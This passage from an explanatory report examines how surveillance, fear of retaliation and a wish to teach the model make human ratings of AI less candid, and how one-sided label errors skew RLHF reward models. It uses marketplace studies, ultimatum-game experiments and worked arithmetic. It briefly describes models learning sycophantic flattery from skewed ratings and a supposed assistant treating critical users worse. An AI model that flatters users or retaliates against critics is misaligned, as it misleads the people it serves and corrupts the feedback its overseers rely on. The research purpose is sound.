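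The survey also sampled adults in general rather than workers under emotion monitoring, and it took place in a country where people often value emotional restraint. Like the interviews, it suggests that feeling watched and hiding emotion go together. It doesn't show how much anyone's behaviour would change if an employer started monitoring emotion.

Chu and Chu (2026), in *When resilience backfires*, surveyed 482 managers at Chinese manufacturers in three waves. Managers who reported more AI surveillance felt less autonomous and more distressed, and the link with distress was stronger among those who considered themselves resilient. Surveying people several times is better than surveying them once, but it doesn't settle whether surveillance causes distress, because a manager who is already distressed may perceive more surveillance than a calm colleague in the same office. The survey measured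 wellbeing, so it doesn't show whether the distressed managers complained less.

Hospitals provide better evidence that observation changes behaviour. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which staff cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when observed and 1.48 times when not. It also cites interviews in which trauma teams said that video review limited how they expressed emotion. De Masi and colleagues are concerned about AI systems that record emergency treatment of children. They warn that models trained on the recordings "would encode performance rather than practice" if doctors and nurses hide their distress or favour actions that look good on film.

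This is an argument about what could happen, and the paper does not include an experiment that trains a model to test it. Staff also know they should wash their hands more often, so being watched pushed them towards better care, whereas masking frustration with an AI tool has no such benefit. In both cases, though, someone who studied only the recorded behaviour would misjudge how people behave when they are not being recorded.

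### Named and anonymous feedback

Employers already ask staff to criticise people with power over them through *upward feedback*, in which employees rate their managers. In a field study published in 1994, the management researcher David Antonioni compared named and anonymous ratings. Employees who had to identify themselves gave their managers higher ratings than those who stayed anonymous, but managers viewed the process more favourably when they knew who had said what.

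Named employees may have given higher ratings to flatter their managers, or anonymous employees may have been unfairly harsh because they didn't have to defend their opinions. The first explanation will seem more plausible to most people who have had to review a boss. But Antonioni had no independent measure of how good the managers were, so the gap shows that names change ratings, not which ratings were more accurate.

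Rating an AI assistant is less personal than rating a manager, so the gap may be smaller. But it could be just as large if the manager championed the tool or reports its success to the board. The agent who found the refund errors would then be rating her manager's decision as well as the software.

Removing a worker's name from her feedback may not protect her. If only four people use the assistant for refunds, the manager can guess who complained, especially if the feedback includes the conversation. Monitoring makes it easier to identify her because the employer can match an unsigned complaint with a log of who used the tool and when. A developer may promise anonymity in good faith without knowing what the employer's software records.

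### How firms check annotators

Annotation firms monitor workers' judgements, which ordinary employers rarely do. They commonly mix in questions with known answers, compare each worker's labels with those of others, and time the work. OpenAI selected the contractors who trained InstructGPT partly by how often their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers. This helped it find people who understood the task, but also filtered out some applicants whose honest opinions differed from the researchers'.

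Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, may comply with a platform's algorithmic surveillance, change how they work or resist it. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025), van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden surveyed 435 crowdworkers in Europe three times to find out when they respond in each of these ways. Workers under more surveillance trusted the system less, thought it less fair and worried more about privacy, and these attitudes influenced how they responded. The associations were stronger when workers felt that the system took their data out of context. For example, a timer takes data out of context if it counts an annotator as slow while she is carefully checking a long medical answer.

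The survey covered crowdwork in general and did not examine the labels people produced, so it does not show whether tracking makes annotators misreport what they think of an AI's output. Tracking could do this in at least two ways. An annotator who is short of time may adopt a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. If many annotators use the same shortcut, their errors will all favour longer answers. An annotator who suspects that a question is a test may give the answer she thinks the firm wants.

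Tracking also catches people who click at random, whose labels are useless. A firm that stopped checking would get more honest disagreement but also more carelessness, and it couldn't distinguish the two using an agreement score. Written explanations help, but in experiments by Schlund and Zitek, students monitored by an AI produced 20% to 27% fewer ideas than those monitored by a person. If annotators respond similarly, the firm would get less explanation from the people whose reasoning it most needs to understand.

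### The European Union's ban

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and in education, except systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count physical states such as pain or tiredness as emotions, so a device that warns a lorry driver she is falling asleep is still legal.

The philosopher Prégent (2026) argues that expected gains in accuracy, a common defence of emotion-detection systems, don't straightforwardly justify using them and may sometimes be a reason for restraint, because some social goods depend on people being able to choose which emotions they show. An employee can hide her irritation from a crude detector but not from a perfect one. A developer might welcome the extra information, but the employee could respond by avoiding the tool.

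The ban does not cover written text, which matters for chatbots. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025 treat the analysis of written content as outside the ban. They also allow a call centre to analyse its customers' voices for anger, but not its employees' voices. An employer in the EU therefore may not analyse an agent's tone of voice to find out whether the AI assistant frustrates her. The ban does not stop it from searching her typed messages for swear words, although data protection law may prevent this.

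## Strategic ratings that anticipate retaliation or teach the AI

An employee may praise an AI tool because her manager could read the rating. People also adjust their ratings because of how the person or system being rated might respond. A regular at a restaurant might keep quiet about bad soup in case the kitchen retaliates at her next meal. She might also complain about soup she quite liked, hoping that the cook will use less salt next week. In both cases, she is trying to influence future meals rather than simply reporting what she thought of the soup.

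AI users can rate strategically to avoid retaliation or to teach the AI, because companies train on ratings and some chatbots remember earlier conversations. Fear of retaliation makes ratings softer, while the wish to teach can make them harsher. The best field evidence on retaliation comes from online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers rate each other.

### Retaliation on eBay

Until spring 2007, a buyer and a seller on eBay could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale, and eBay published every rating immediately. A seller who received a bad rating could therefore give one back. The buyer had usually done little to deserve it, since buyers pay first and sellers have most of the opportunities to cheat. The rating could still hurt the buyer, because about 65% of traders had both bought and sold, and eBay combined their ratings from both roles into one score.

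Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 sales in seven countries while advising eBay on a new system. The two sides' ratings matched much more closely when the seller rated second (a correlation of 0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). Shared annoyance over a bad sale would not alone explain why the order mattered so much. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own took a median of less than a day, compared with about three days when the buyer's rating had been positive.

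Retaliation occurred in under 1.2% of the sales that both sides rated, but sellers seldom need to retaliate if the threat already deters buyers from complaining. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of sales, and that many gave no rating because they feared retaliation. In one of the datasets, 67% of eBay members had 100% positive ratings.

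In 2007 eBay kept its open ratings but also let buyers give sellers one to five stars on four points, such as the accuracy of the item's description. Sellers saw only their average stars, and only after at least ten ratings, so they could not easily tell who had marked them down. The researchers could then compare two ratings of the same sale by the same buyer. Around 15% of buyers whose stars averaged about 1, the lowest possible score, had openly rated the seller as positive, as had 30% of those whose stars averaged about 2.

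Buyers who hid one-star scores behind a positive rating almost never received a negative rating from the seller in return. The probability was 0.004, compared with 0.468 for buyers who gave an openly negative rating.

Some of these buyers may have thought that one star was the best score. Averages of 1 or 2 made up slightly less than 2% of the total, so false praise was a small part of eBay's feedback. If the estimate of 21% is roughly right, buyers hid far more dissatisfaction by saying nothing.

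To find out how protected ratings affect a market, Bolton and colleagues had 192 students in Cologne trade with each other for 60 rounds. Sellers learned the price and then chose how good the product would be. Buyers had no way to cheat, so the researchers could treat any bad rating from a seller as retaliation. One group of markets used eBay's old open system, and another added star ratings that only buyers could give. In a third, neither side saw the other's rating before giving its own.

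For products of the same quality and price, buyers were about 8 percentage points more likely to give a neutral or negative rating under either new system. Ratings also became better predictors of quality. A seller with ten more positive ratings than negative ones had about a 50% chance of delivering a high-quality product under the old system and about an 80% chance under the new ones.

Fewer buyers gave ratings when the ratings were hidden. Under the open system, a trader could praise someone in the hope of being praised in return, which brought in ratings of sales that had gone well. When both sides rated blind, the share of buyers who gave a rating fell from about 80% to 68%. With the extra stars, it was 77%.

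### Hidden reviews on Airbnb

Airbnb tested blind reviews in May and June 2014 in an experiment described in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021). In the control group, a review appeared as soon as a guest or host submitted it. In the treatment group, neither could see the other's review until both had submitted one or the review period had ended.

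Guests became slightly more critical. The share of their ratings that were five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of their reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. But they gave 31% fewer one-star ratings. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020), a summary of the work by two of the researchers, attributes this drop to less retaliation. Airbnb extended the system to everyone in July 2014, and three- and four-star ratings then became more common.

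Unlike the students in Cologne, Airbnb's customers also reviewed more often when they reviewed blind. The review rate rose by about 2% among guests and 10% among hosts. Holtz and Fradkin attribute the increase to curiosity, since writing a review was now the quickest way to read the other person's.

These effects are modest, and Fradkin and colleagues found that they did not reduce *adverse selection*, where customers end up with poor sellers because they can't tell them from good ones. More candid feedback may not improve decisions if it changes only a few ratings.

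Blind reviews also remove only one reason to inflate a rating, the fear of retaliation. Airbnb asks guests whether they would recommend a place and never publishes the answers. *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews*, a preliminary draft from the same project by Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues (2015), reports that 6% of guests who said no still gave five stars in public. Some did so even when reviews were blind. Guests who disliked a place were more likely to give it four or five stars if they had rented a room in the host's home than if they had rented the whole property. The researchers suspect that meeting hosts made guests reluctant to hurt them.

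The draft also estimates that written reviews missed 56% of guests' bad experiences, mostly because of who chose to write a review. As on eBay, missing reviews probably hid more bad experiences than falsely positive reviews did.

People may also inflate ratings out of sympathy. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, ratings rose steadily from 2005, and by 2014, 80.7% were between 4.75 and 5 out of 5. Holtz and Fradkin explain that clients felt bad about giving low ratings because they make it hard for freelancers to find work. Private feedback, which did not affect a freelancer's prospects in the same way, did not rise similarly.

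### How an AI assistant could retaliate

Chatbots do not publish scores of their users, so a thumbs-down can't lose anyone a sale or a holiday flat, but a user might still fear less visible retaliation. An assistant that remembers her might treat her as a difficult customer in later conversations, or the company might restrict her account or switch her to a more cautious model. None of the evidence so far shows a company doing this because of a bad rating, but, as with monitoring, a mistaken belief that it happens could be enough to change how people rate.

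The eBay figures probably overstate how much fear of retaliation affects AI feedback. A buyer who complained openly had a nearly even chance of getting a bad rating in return, and could look up whether a seller had retaliated before. A chatbot user who gives an ordinary thumbs-down presumably has a close to zero chance of any penalty, although she has no way to check.

A chatbot user is in one respect in a worse position than an Airbnb guest, because she may rate the assistant in the middle of a task and need it for the next step. The guest writes a review after going home and may never deal with the host again. Users who have years of stored conversations, or whose employer allows only one product, also can't easily switch to another assistant. If fear of retaliation affects AI feedback at all, it is most likely to affect feedback from these users.

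### Training an AI to be fair

A user who expects her ratings to improve an assistant has a reason to be stricter. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied this motive in five experiments using the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer suggests how to split $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their share. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about $3.

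Participants played as responders and received offers from both an AI and other people. The researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. These participants gave up money to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

A 2023 paper by the same team, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, describes two experiments with this design. In the first, 213 people each played 24 rounds with offers from $1 to $6. In every round, the training group saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI". They rejected low offers ($3 or less) more often than the control group did, by about 0.36 standard deviations, judging from the test statistics.

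That group expected to face the AI in a later session, so they may have been trying to protect their own future earnings. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group who read that only other people would face the AI. This new group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training an AI for themselves. Both groups differed from the control group by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

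Participants gave up very little money by rejecting low offers. The researchers paid a bonus of 5% of what the participant had earned in one randomly chosen round. If every offer came up equally often, a person who rejected all offers of $3 or less gave up about five cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less principled with more at stake. But people also give up very little when they give a thumbs-down, so the low stakes are not a serious problem for applying the result to ratings.

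The webcam icon is a bigger concern, because people who feel watched may act as they think they should. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that participants in one of the 2024 experiments still gave up money when the researchers removed the icon. The icon is therefore an unlikely cause, but people who read that their choices will train an AI still know that someone is recording those choices.

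Participants returned two or three days later and played again, knowing this time that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session kept playing the same way. The researchers call this a habit, though some people may have wanted to be consistent. If annotators behave similarly, a developer couldn't recover their ordinary preferences just by telling them that it won't train on their next batch of answers.

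The participants' motive is also uncertain. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool said that the team had not asked about it, and suggested that participants might have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers without thinking much about the consequences.

A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), made fairness unprofitable to test whether people deliberate. In its three experiments, the AI would learn to respond to proposals instead of making them, and participants or other people would make those proposals in a later session. A participant who wanted the most money should accept low offers, because she would keep the money now and teach the AI to accept low offers from her later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers concluded that participants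 relied more on intuition than on deliberation. That is plausible, but a participant could also have thought carefully and decided that a fair AI was worth more to her than a few cents.

Telling people what happens to their data can therefore make their feedback more demanding. However, the responders had nothing to fear from the AI or its developer, and they were choosing how to split money rather than rating the AI's work. A chatbot notice often states both that the company uses ratings to improve the model and that its staff may review the conversation. The first statement may make a user stricter, while the second may make her more guarded, and the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

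### Steering a recommendation feed

Treiman began thinking about this subject while scrolling through social media. She told the reporter that if she stopped on a video for a few seconds, the algorithm showed her more like it. To see fewer videos of some kinds, she swipes past them quickly or doesn't click on them.

A platform that treats viewing time as a measure of interest would wrongly record that a video bored her when she was curious about it but swiped past because she didn't want ten more like it. Viewing time is normally implicit feedback, but she is using it to give an instruction. One researcher's habit does not show how many people do this, though anyone who notices how a feed responds can do it.

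Computer scientists have studied related behaviour as *strategic manipulation*, in research that Treiman and colleagues review. They study settings where people can change the data an algorithm sees by giving something up, and where the designer tries to allow for this. They usually assume that people respond in the way that benefits them most. The participants in the 2025 experiments did not, so a developer who relied on that assumption to correct their data would adjust it in the wrong direction.

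People can also teach an AI to behave badly. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to be racist and sexist, and Microsoft shut down the account within 16 hours.

### Experience and considered values

Suppose two people show a chatbot their business plans and both get a flattering reply. The first enjoys it but gives it a thumbs-down, because she thinks an assistant should find the weak points. The second finds it useless but gives it a thumbs-up, because he worries the assistant will be less helpful if he criticises it.

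Neither rating shows how the person felt about the reply. His hides a bad experience and gives the developer nothing useful. Hers would mislead a developer who wants to know whether she enjoyed the reply, but she is being candid about how she thinks an assistant should behave.

Developers have good reason to train on a rater's considered judgement rather than her immediate pleasure. If raters had thought about what the model would learn and rated more strictly, the update that OpenAI withdrew might have been less flattering.

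To oversee the AI, the developer also needs to know that she enjoyed the flattery. If most people who enjoy flattery rate it low on principle, the ratings will make it look as if flattery annoys users, and a safety team may underestimate how easily flattery could win them over.

Training an AI on people's considered values can also leave it poorly prepared for the conditions in which it has to work. Treiman gives the example of people driving especially carefully because they know they are training a self-driving car. A car that learned only from this careful driving might be more dangerous in St. Louis, where drivers often run yellow lights.

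Users who want to teach an AI may also exaggerate. Someone who would like slightly shorter answers might give every long one a thumbs-down because she thinks milder feedback will change nothing. A developer can tell from her ratings that she prefers shorter answers, but not how strongly, and users who want more detail may be exaggerating in the opposite direction.

A developer can't tell from a single thumbs-down whether the user had a bad experience or was trying to teach the model. eBay and Airbnb could see how what people said openly differed from what they thought only because they also asked for feedback that the other party couldn't trace back to the person who gave it.

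## How less candid ratings distort a reward model

When raters misreport in a consistent direction, they can teach a reward model the wrong preference, because their errors don't cancel out as careless ones largely do. The developer may be unable to detect this from the ratings alone.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose people compare two answers to the same prompt, A and B:

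*P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))*

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks A, *a* and *b* are the rewards (scores) that the model gives to A and B, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. The right-hand side is the *logistic function*, which turns any gap between two rewards into a probability. The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal and 80% if A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's.

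Training uses the formula in reverse. The developer starts from people's picks and adjusts the rewards to make those picks as probable as possible, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. If many people judge the same pair, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share of the picks to B's. For an 80% to 20% split, that is ln 4, or about 1.39. This example uses one pair and many raters to keep the arithmetic simple, but real datasets often have only one label per pair, so the model has to pool information from similar pairs.

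Some loss of candour does no harm, because only the gap between answers matters. If every rater adds a point to every answer out of politeness, the gaps stay the same. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this kind of change on graded ratings. Shifting the ratings systematically hardly changed the reward model's benchmark scores, while replacing half of the labels with arbitrary ones lowered the scores moderately. Politeness or fear distorts the reward model when it favours one kind of answer over another.

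### Random errors and one-sided errors

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A, and 10% of all labels flip at random because people misclick. Nine-tenths of those who prefer A report it (72% of all labels), and a tenth of the others pick A by mistake (2%), so the developer sees 74% for A. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 1.05, so the reward model understates A's lead but still ranks A first. Random flips pull the result towards 50% but can't push it past 50% unless more than half of the labels flip.

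Now suppose that one answer points out a flaw in the user's business plan and the other flatters her. Sixty percent of raters prefer the frank answer, but one in five of those reports preferring the flattering one. The frank answer then gets 48% of the labels, its log-odds drop from 0.41 to −0.08, and the reward model ranks the flattering answer first. Only 12% of the labels are false, hardly more than in the misclick example. If 12% of the labels had flipped at random, the frank answer would still have won, with about 58% of the labels.

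More data helps with random errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Performance still followed the same trend as with clean labels, only slightly less tightly. The researchers suspect that it takes more samples for the noise to average out.

When errors are one-sided, more ratings make a developer more confident in a skewed result. With 100 ratings in the flattery example, the 95% confidence interval for the frank answer's share runs from about 38% to 58%, so the developer would rightly be unsure which answer people prefer. With 10,000 ratings, it runs from 47% to 49%, so she would be confident that most people prefer the flattering answer, although 60% prefer the frank one.

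*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a general formula for this effect. If a fraction *f* of the labels comes from raters whose circumstances change their probability of picking an answer by δ, the overall probability changes by *f* × δ, however many labels the developer collects. The paper considers annotators under sustained stress, but the formula also applies to annotators who know about a monitor. If these annotators supply 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the flattering answer, the overall probability of picking it rises by 3 points.

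They also point out that annotators who share an employer may err together. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. A developer who ignores this will calculate a confidence interval that is too narrow as well as centred on the wrong value. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and nobody has measured such correlations among RLHF annotators.

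### How training enlarges a small shift

A shift of a few points in the ratings can change a model's behaviour much more. Besides rewarding high scores, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from where it started. In the idealised version of this training, the odds of giving one answer rather than another change as follows:

*new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / λ)*

λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give the frank and the flattering answer, and λ is 0.1 (also an invented figure). With candid ratings, the frank answer becomes about 58 times as likely as the flattering one. With the distorted ratings, the flattering answer becomes 2.2 times as likely as the frank one, so the model would give the frank answer 31% of the time instead of 98%. Real training only approximates this, so the change could be smaller.

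Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, applied the same mathematics to models that agree with users' false beliefs. They proved that weak optimisation makes agreement more common if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. They then took many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

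Shapira and colleagues also note that a few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences, because the average is taken over log-odds. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers. In nine, the answer that agrees with the user wins narrowly, 55% to 45%. In the tenth, it endorses something dangerous and loses 95% to 5%. The average log-odds are −0.11, so the reward model favours correcting the user. If raters soften their judgement so that the dangerous answer loses only 80% to 20%, the average becomes 0.04 and the reward model favours agreement. A monitor that made people soften only their most serious objections could reverse the result.

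Standard quality checks may miss the damage that inaccurate ratings do to a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on labels that had been flipped at random. The average gap in score between better and worse answers halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. But developers usually check how often a reward model ranks a pair correctly, and flipping 10% of labels lowered this accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With half of the labels flipped, choosing the highest-scoring answer was no better than choosing at random, yet the chosen answer's score still rose as the number of candidate answers increased.

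Wu also flipped 30% of the labels in two more selective ways. Flipping labels on the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact, but flipping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. People are probably more willing to misreport a slight preference than to praise an answer they find terrible. If so, a loss of candour would do more damage than the same number of random misclicks.

### When dissatisfied users go quiet

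The third invented example is about selective silence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 conversations go badly. Of the dissatisfied users, 10% give a thumbs-down, and 5% of the satisfied users give a thumbs-up. The developer gets 60 ratings, of which 20, or 33%, are negative.

Users then learn that the company flags conversations, and dissatisfied users rate half as often. The developer now gets 10 negative ratings out of 50, or 20%. The product seems much better, although it hasn't changed.

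Both groups now happen to rate equally often, so 20% is also the true share of bad conversations. The new figure is accurate, but conversations have not improved. A developer who still corrected for dissatisfied users rating twice as often, as they used to, would estimate that only 11% of conversations go badly.

She can't find the right correction in the ratings themselves. All of these situations produce 10 negative and 40 positive ratings from 1,000 conversations:

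| Conversations that go badly | Dissatisfied users who rate | Satisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% | 8% |

Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. The developer has two counts and three unknowns, so she can't tell whether the product has improved or critics are holding back. Another million conversations would make the counts more precise but leave the same range of explanations.

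Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, demonstrated the problem at Cisco with simulated users. They took a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer and treated those scores as the truth. By that measure, 62.5% of the answers were good. In the simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating. A plain average of the ratings estimated that 26% of the answers were good. A statistical model that reweighted the ratings by topic estimated 36%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 40%. In 50 repeated simulations, that model's interval never contained the true value.

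The results improved when the model was given rough rates for how often people use the rating buttons, about 7% for satisfied users and about 2.5 times that for dissatisfied users. The estimate rose to 55%, and the interval contained the true value in all 50 simulations, though it was typically 40 percentage points wide. The assumed rates were close to those in the simulation, so the test was easier than real use would be.

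Morandi and Viswanathan recommend setting these rates once and keeping them for as long as the feedback interface stays the same. That advice fails if people learn about a monitor. Dissatisfied users then leave ratings less often, even though the interface hasn't changed, and the developer applies an outdated correction. The method also assumes that everyone who leaves a rating is honest.

Implicit feedback has the same gap. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may like an answer without copying it, so a missing reaction doesn't mean dislike. Some answers also attract more reactions than others regardless of quality. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) extends the identification problem to biased users. From observation alone, a biased user can look identical to an unbiased one whose rewards are on a different scale, so the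 developer has to change something and see how people react to tell them apart.

### Differences between groups and topics

Monitoring is unlikely to reduce candour evenly, because people have more to hide in some conversations than in others. If the reduction were the same for everyone and on every topic, a developer could still use the ratings to compare one part of a product with another.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations about code, 200 of which go badly, and 1,000 about mental health, 300 of which go badly. Satisfied users rate 5% of conversations on either topic. Dissatisfied users rate 10% of conversations about code but only 2% of those about mental health, because they fear that someone will read the chat. The developer sees 33% negative ratings for code and 15% for mental health, so she would probably assign her engineers to code, even though more of the mental health conversations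 go badly.

A reward model can similarly predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the answer. This was a risk when Nie and colleagues trained models to predict user reactions to Meta's social characters, because the ratio of positive to negative labels differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. If people stop criticising answers about mental health, a model trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could learn to score answers higher just because they are about that subject. Comparisons between two answers to the same prompt are less vulnerable to this, since both answers share the subject.

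Honest raters can still produce a skewed model if the wrong mix of people rates each topic. In *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026), the person who assigns rating tasks causes this deliberately by choosing who judges health questions and who judges political ones. Everyone tells the truth and has the expected workload, and the organisation's participation checks find nothing wrong. Monitoring could have a similar effect by accident. If people with chronic illnesses stop rating health answers but keep rating recipes, their total number of ratings may look normal while the model learns about medical advice mainly from people who rarely need it.

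### Bias in real preference data

Researchers have found biases in real labels large enough to change results, although none of the following studies looked at monitoring. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed two datasets of human judgements about AI and removed the annotators whose answers were least consistent. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority judgement of whether something was harmful. It also moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators' errors leaned in one direction, so they did not cancel out.

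That filter would not catch an annotator who misreports out of caution, because if she always picks the polite answer, whatever she really thinks, her ratings are consistent.

Public rankings of AI models can be even more fragile. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between answers from two anonymous models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models rank highest, and cites research in which a few hundred manipulated votes out of 1.7 million had a similar effect. Both are worst cases, because somebody picked the votes to do the most damage. People who keep quiet for their own reasons would rarely be the few whose votes decide a ranking.

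Other evidence suggests that raters' bias towards flattery is limited. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including one from Chatbot Arena. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Some bias also arises in the reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated the effect of vagueness or jargon and found that models standing in for human judges departed from human preferences more than half of the time. So if a reward model favours evasive answers, its developer can't assume that the raters were being evasive.

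### Corrections for false labels

Many methods for handling false labels build on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself and skips the separate reward model. In a standard correction, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label flips at random with the same known probability ε, which must be below one half. For a pair with many labels, their method amounts to this adjustment:

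*corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)*

In the misclick example, the formula turns 74% back into the true figure of 80%. In the flattery example, where 12% of the labels are false, it turns 48% into 47%, slightly further from the true 60%. The formula moves every result further from 50%, so it can't restore a majority that has already become a minority. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their method's error shrinks as data accumulates, but the proof assumes that labels are flipped at random.

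Researchers often test such methods on random errors too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swapped the labels on a fixed proportion of randomly chosen pairs in its noise experiments, and described this as a standard protocol. A method that passes this test can cope with misclicks, but may still fail when raters are afraid to be candid.

Newer methods only partly relax the assumption. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the error rate vary from pair to pair, for example with the length of the answers, but still assumes that errors within a pair are equally likely in either direction. If 12% of a pair's labels are false, all in the same direction, a 60% majority can fall to 48%. The paper's formula could explain that drop only if 60% of the labels were false.

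Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, allow for errors being more common in one direction than the other. They argue that this imbalance makes no difference, because a developer can even out the errors by shuffling which answer comes first. Shuffling does correct for a rater who tends to click on the left, but a rater who reports preferring the flattering answer will do so whichever side it appears on, so the split stays at 48 to 52.

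Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, come closest to handling directed misreporting, since their theory lets errors depend on what the answers contain. Their method weights each label between 0 and 1, gives less weight to labels that contradict the fitted model, and can reverse those that contradict it most. When they flipped 10% to 30% of the labels, the trained model's win rate didn't fall as the share grew.

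However, the method needs a roughly correct starting point, which requires most comparisons to be reliable. If enough people misreport their preferences about frank answers to reverse the majority, the honest labels look wrong. Other comparisons might still show that people value frankness, but only if people rated those candidly.

Luo and colleagues also calculated how little a single label reveals about whether it is false. If people truly split 60 to 40 on a pair, and false and honest labels are equally common, even someone who knew the true split would misjudge whether a given label was false 40% of the time. Current detectors have trouble even with planted errors. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tested its method by flipping 20% of the labels. The method rated a flipped label as more suspicious than an untouched one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

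A developer can reduce the distortion by adding knowledge that doesn't come from the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up scores for named traits and can't give a positive weight to an undesirable one, such as sycophancy. Without that rule, the model rewarded sycophancy, even though its training labels came from an AI following written principles against it. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, which requires software that reliably recognises such answers. Researchers can also estimate how strongly each label affected the reward model, which helped them detect biased labellers and steer non-experts towards experts' judgements in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025).

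A rule or penalty protects only against a bias the developer already suspects. For example, penalising flattery does not make up for the missing feedback from users who got dangerous medical advice and didn't report it.

### Strategic annotators

Economists try to make honesty the rater's best choice. Raters who understand how a developer combines their labels can gain influence by misreporting, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a single rater exaggerates a preference about something nobody else cares about. In the worst case, there is no limit to how much this degrades the trained model.

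*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) proposes giving more weight to labellers whose feedback proves accurate, so that lying reduces their influence. But a labeller who wants to stay out of trouble may not mind losing influence. Judging accuracy by agreement with other labellers would also penalise honest dissent, as annotation firms' agreement checks do.

Paying for candour might work better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check them. One of these, the *Bayesian truth serum*, pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The bonus would have to be worth more to an annotator than the risk she sees in being frank. A firm that pays a few cents per label would struggle to offer that much to someone who fears losing her job. These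 schemes also don't help with ordinary users, who aren't paid for a thumbs-down.

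## Feedback loops in deployed AI products

The developer of a live AI product trains on users' feedback, releases a new version and collects feedback on that. If users are less candid in one round, this affects the version they use and judge in the next.

### From a missing complaint to the next release

Suppose users learn that a chatbot company flags conversations, and they become reluctant to complain about its answers on mental health, though they still complain about code. The company's dashboard shows fewer complaints, so its managers think the product has improved. The next round of training favours whatever drew no complaint, including some bad answers about mental health. The company then tests the new version on the same users, who are still reluctant to complain about those answers.

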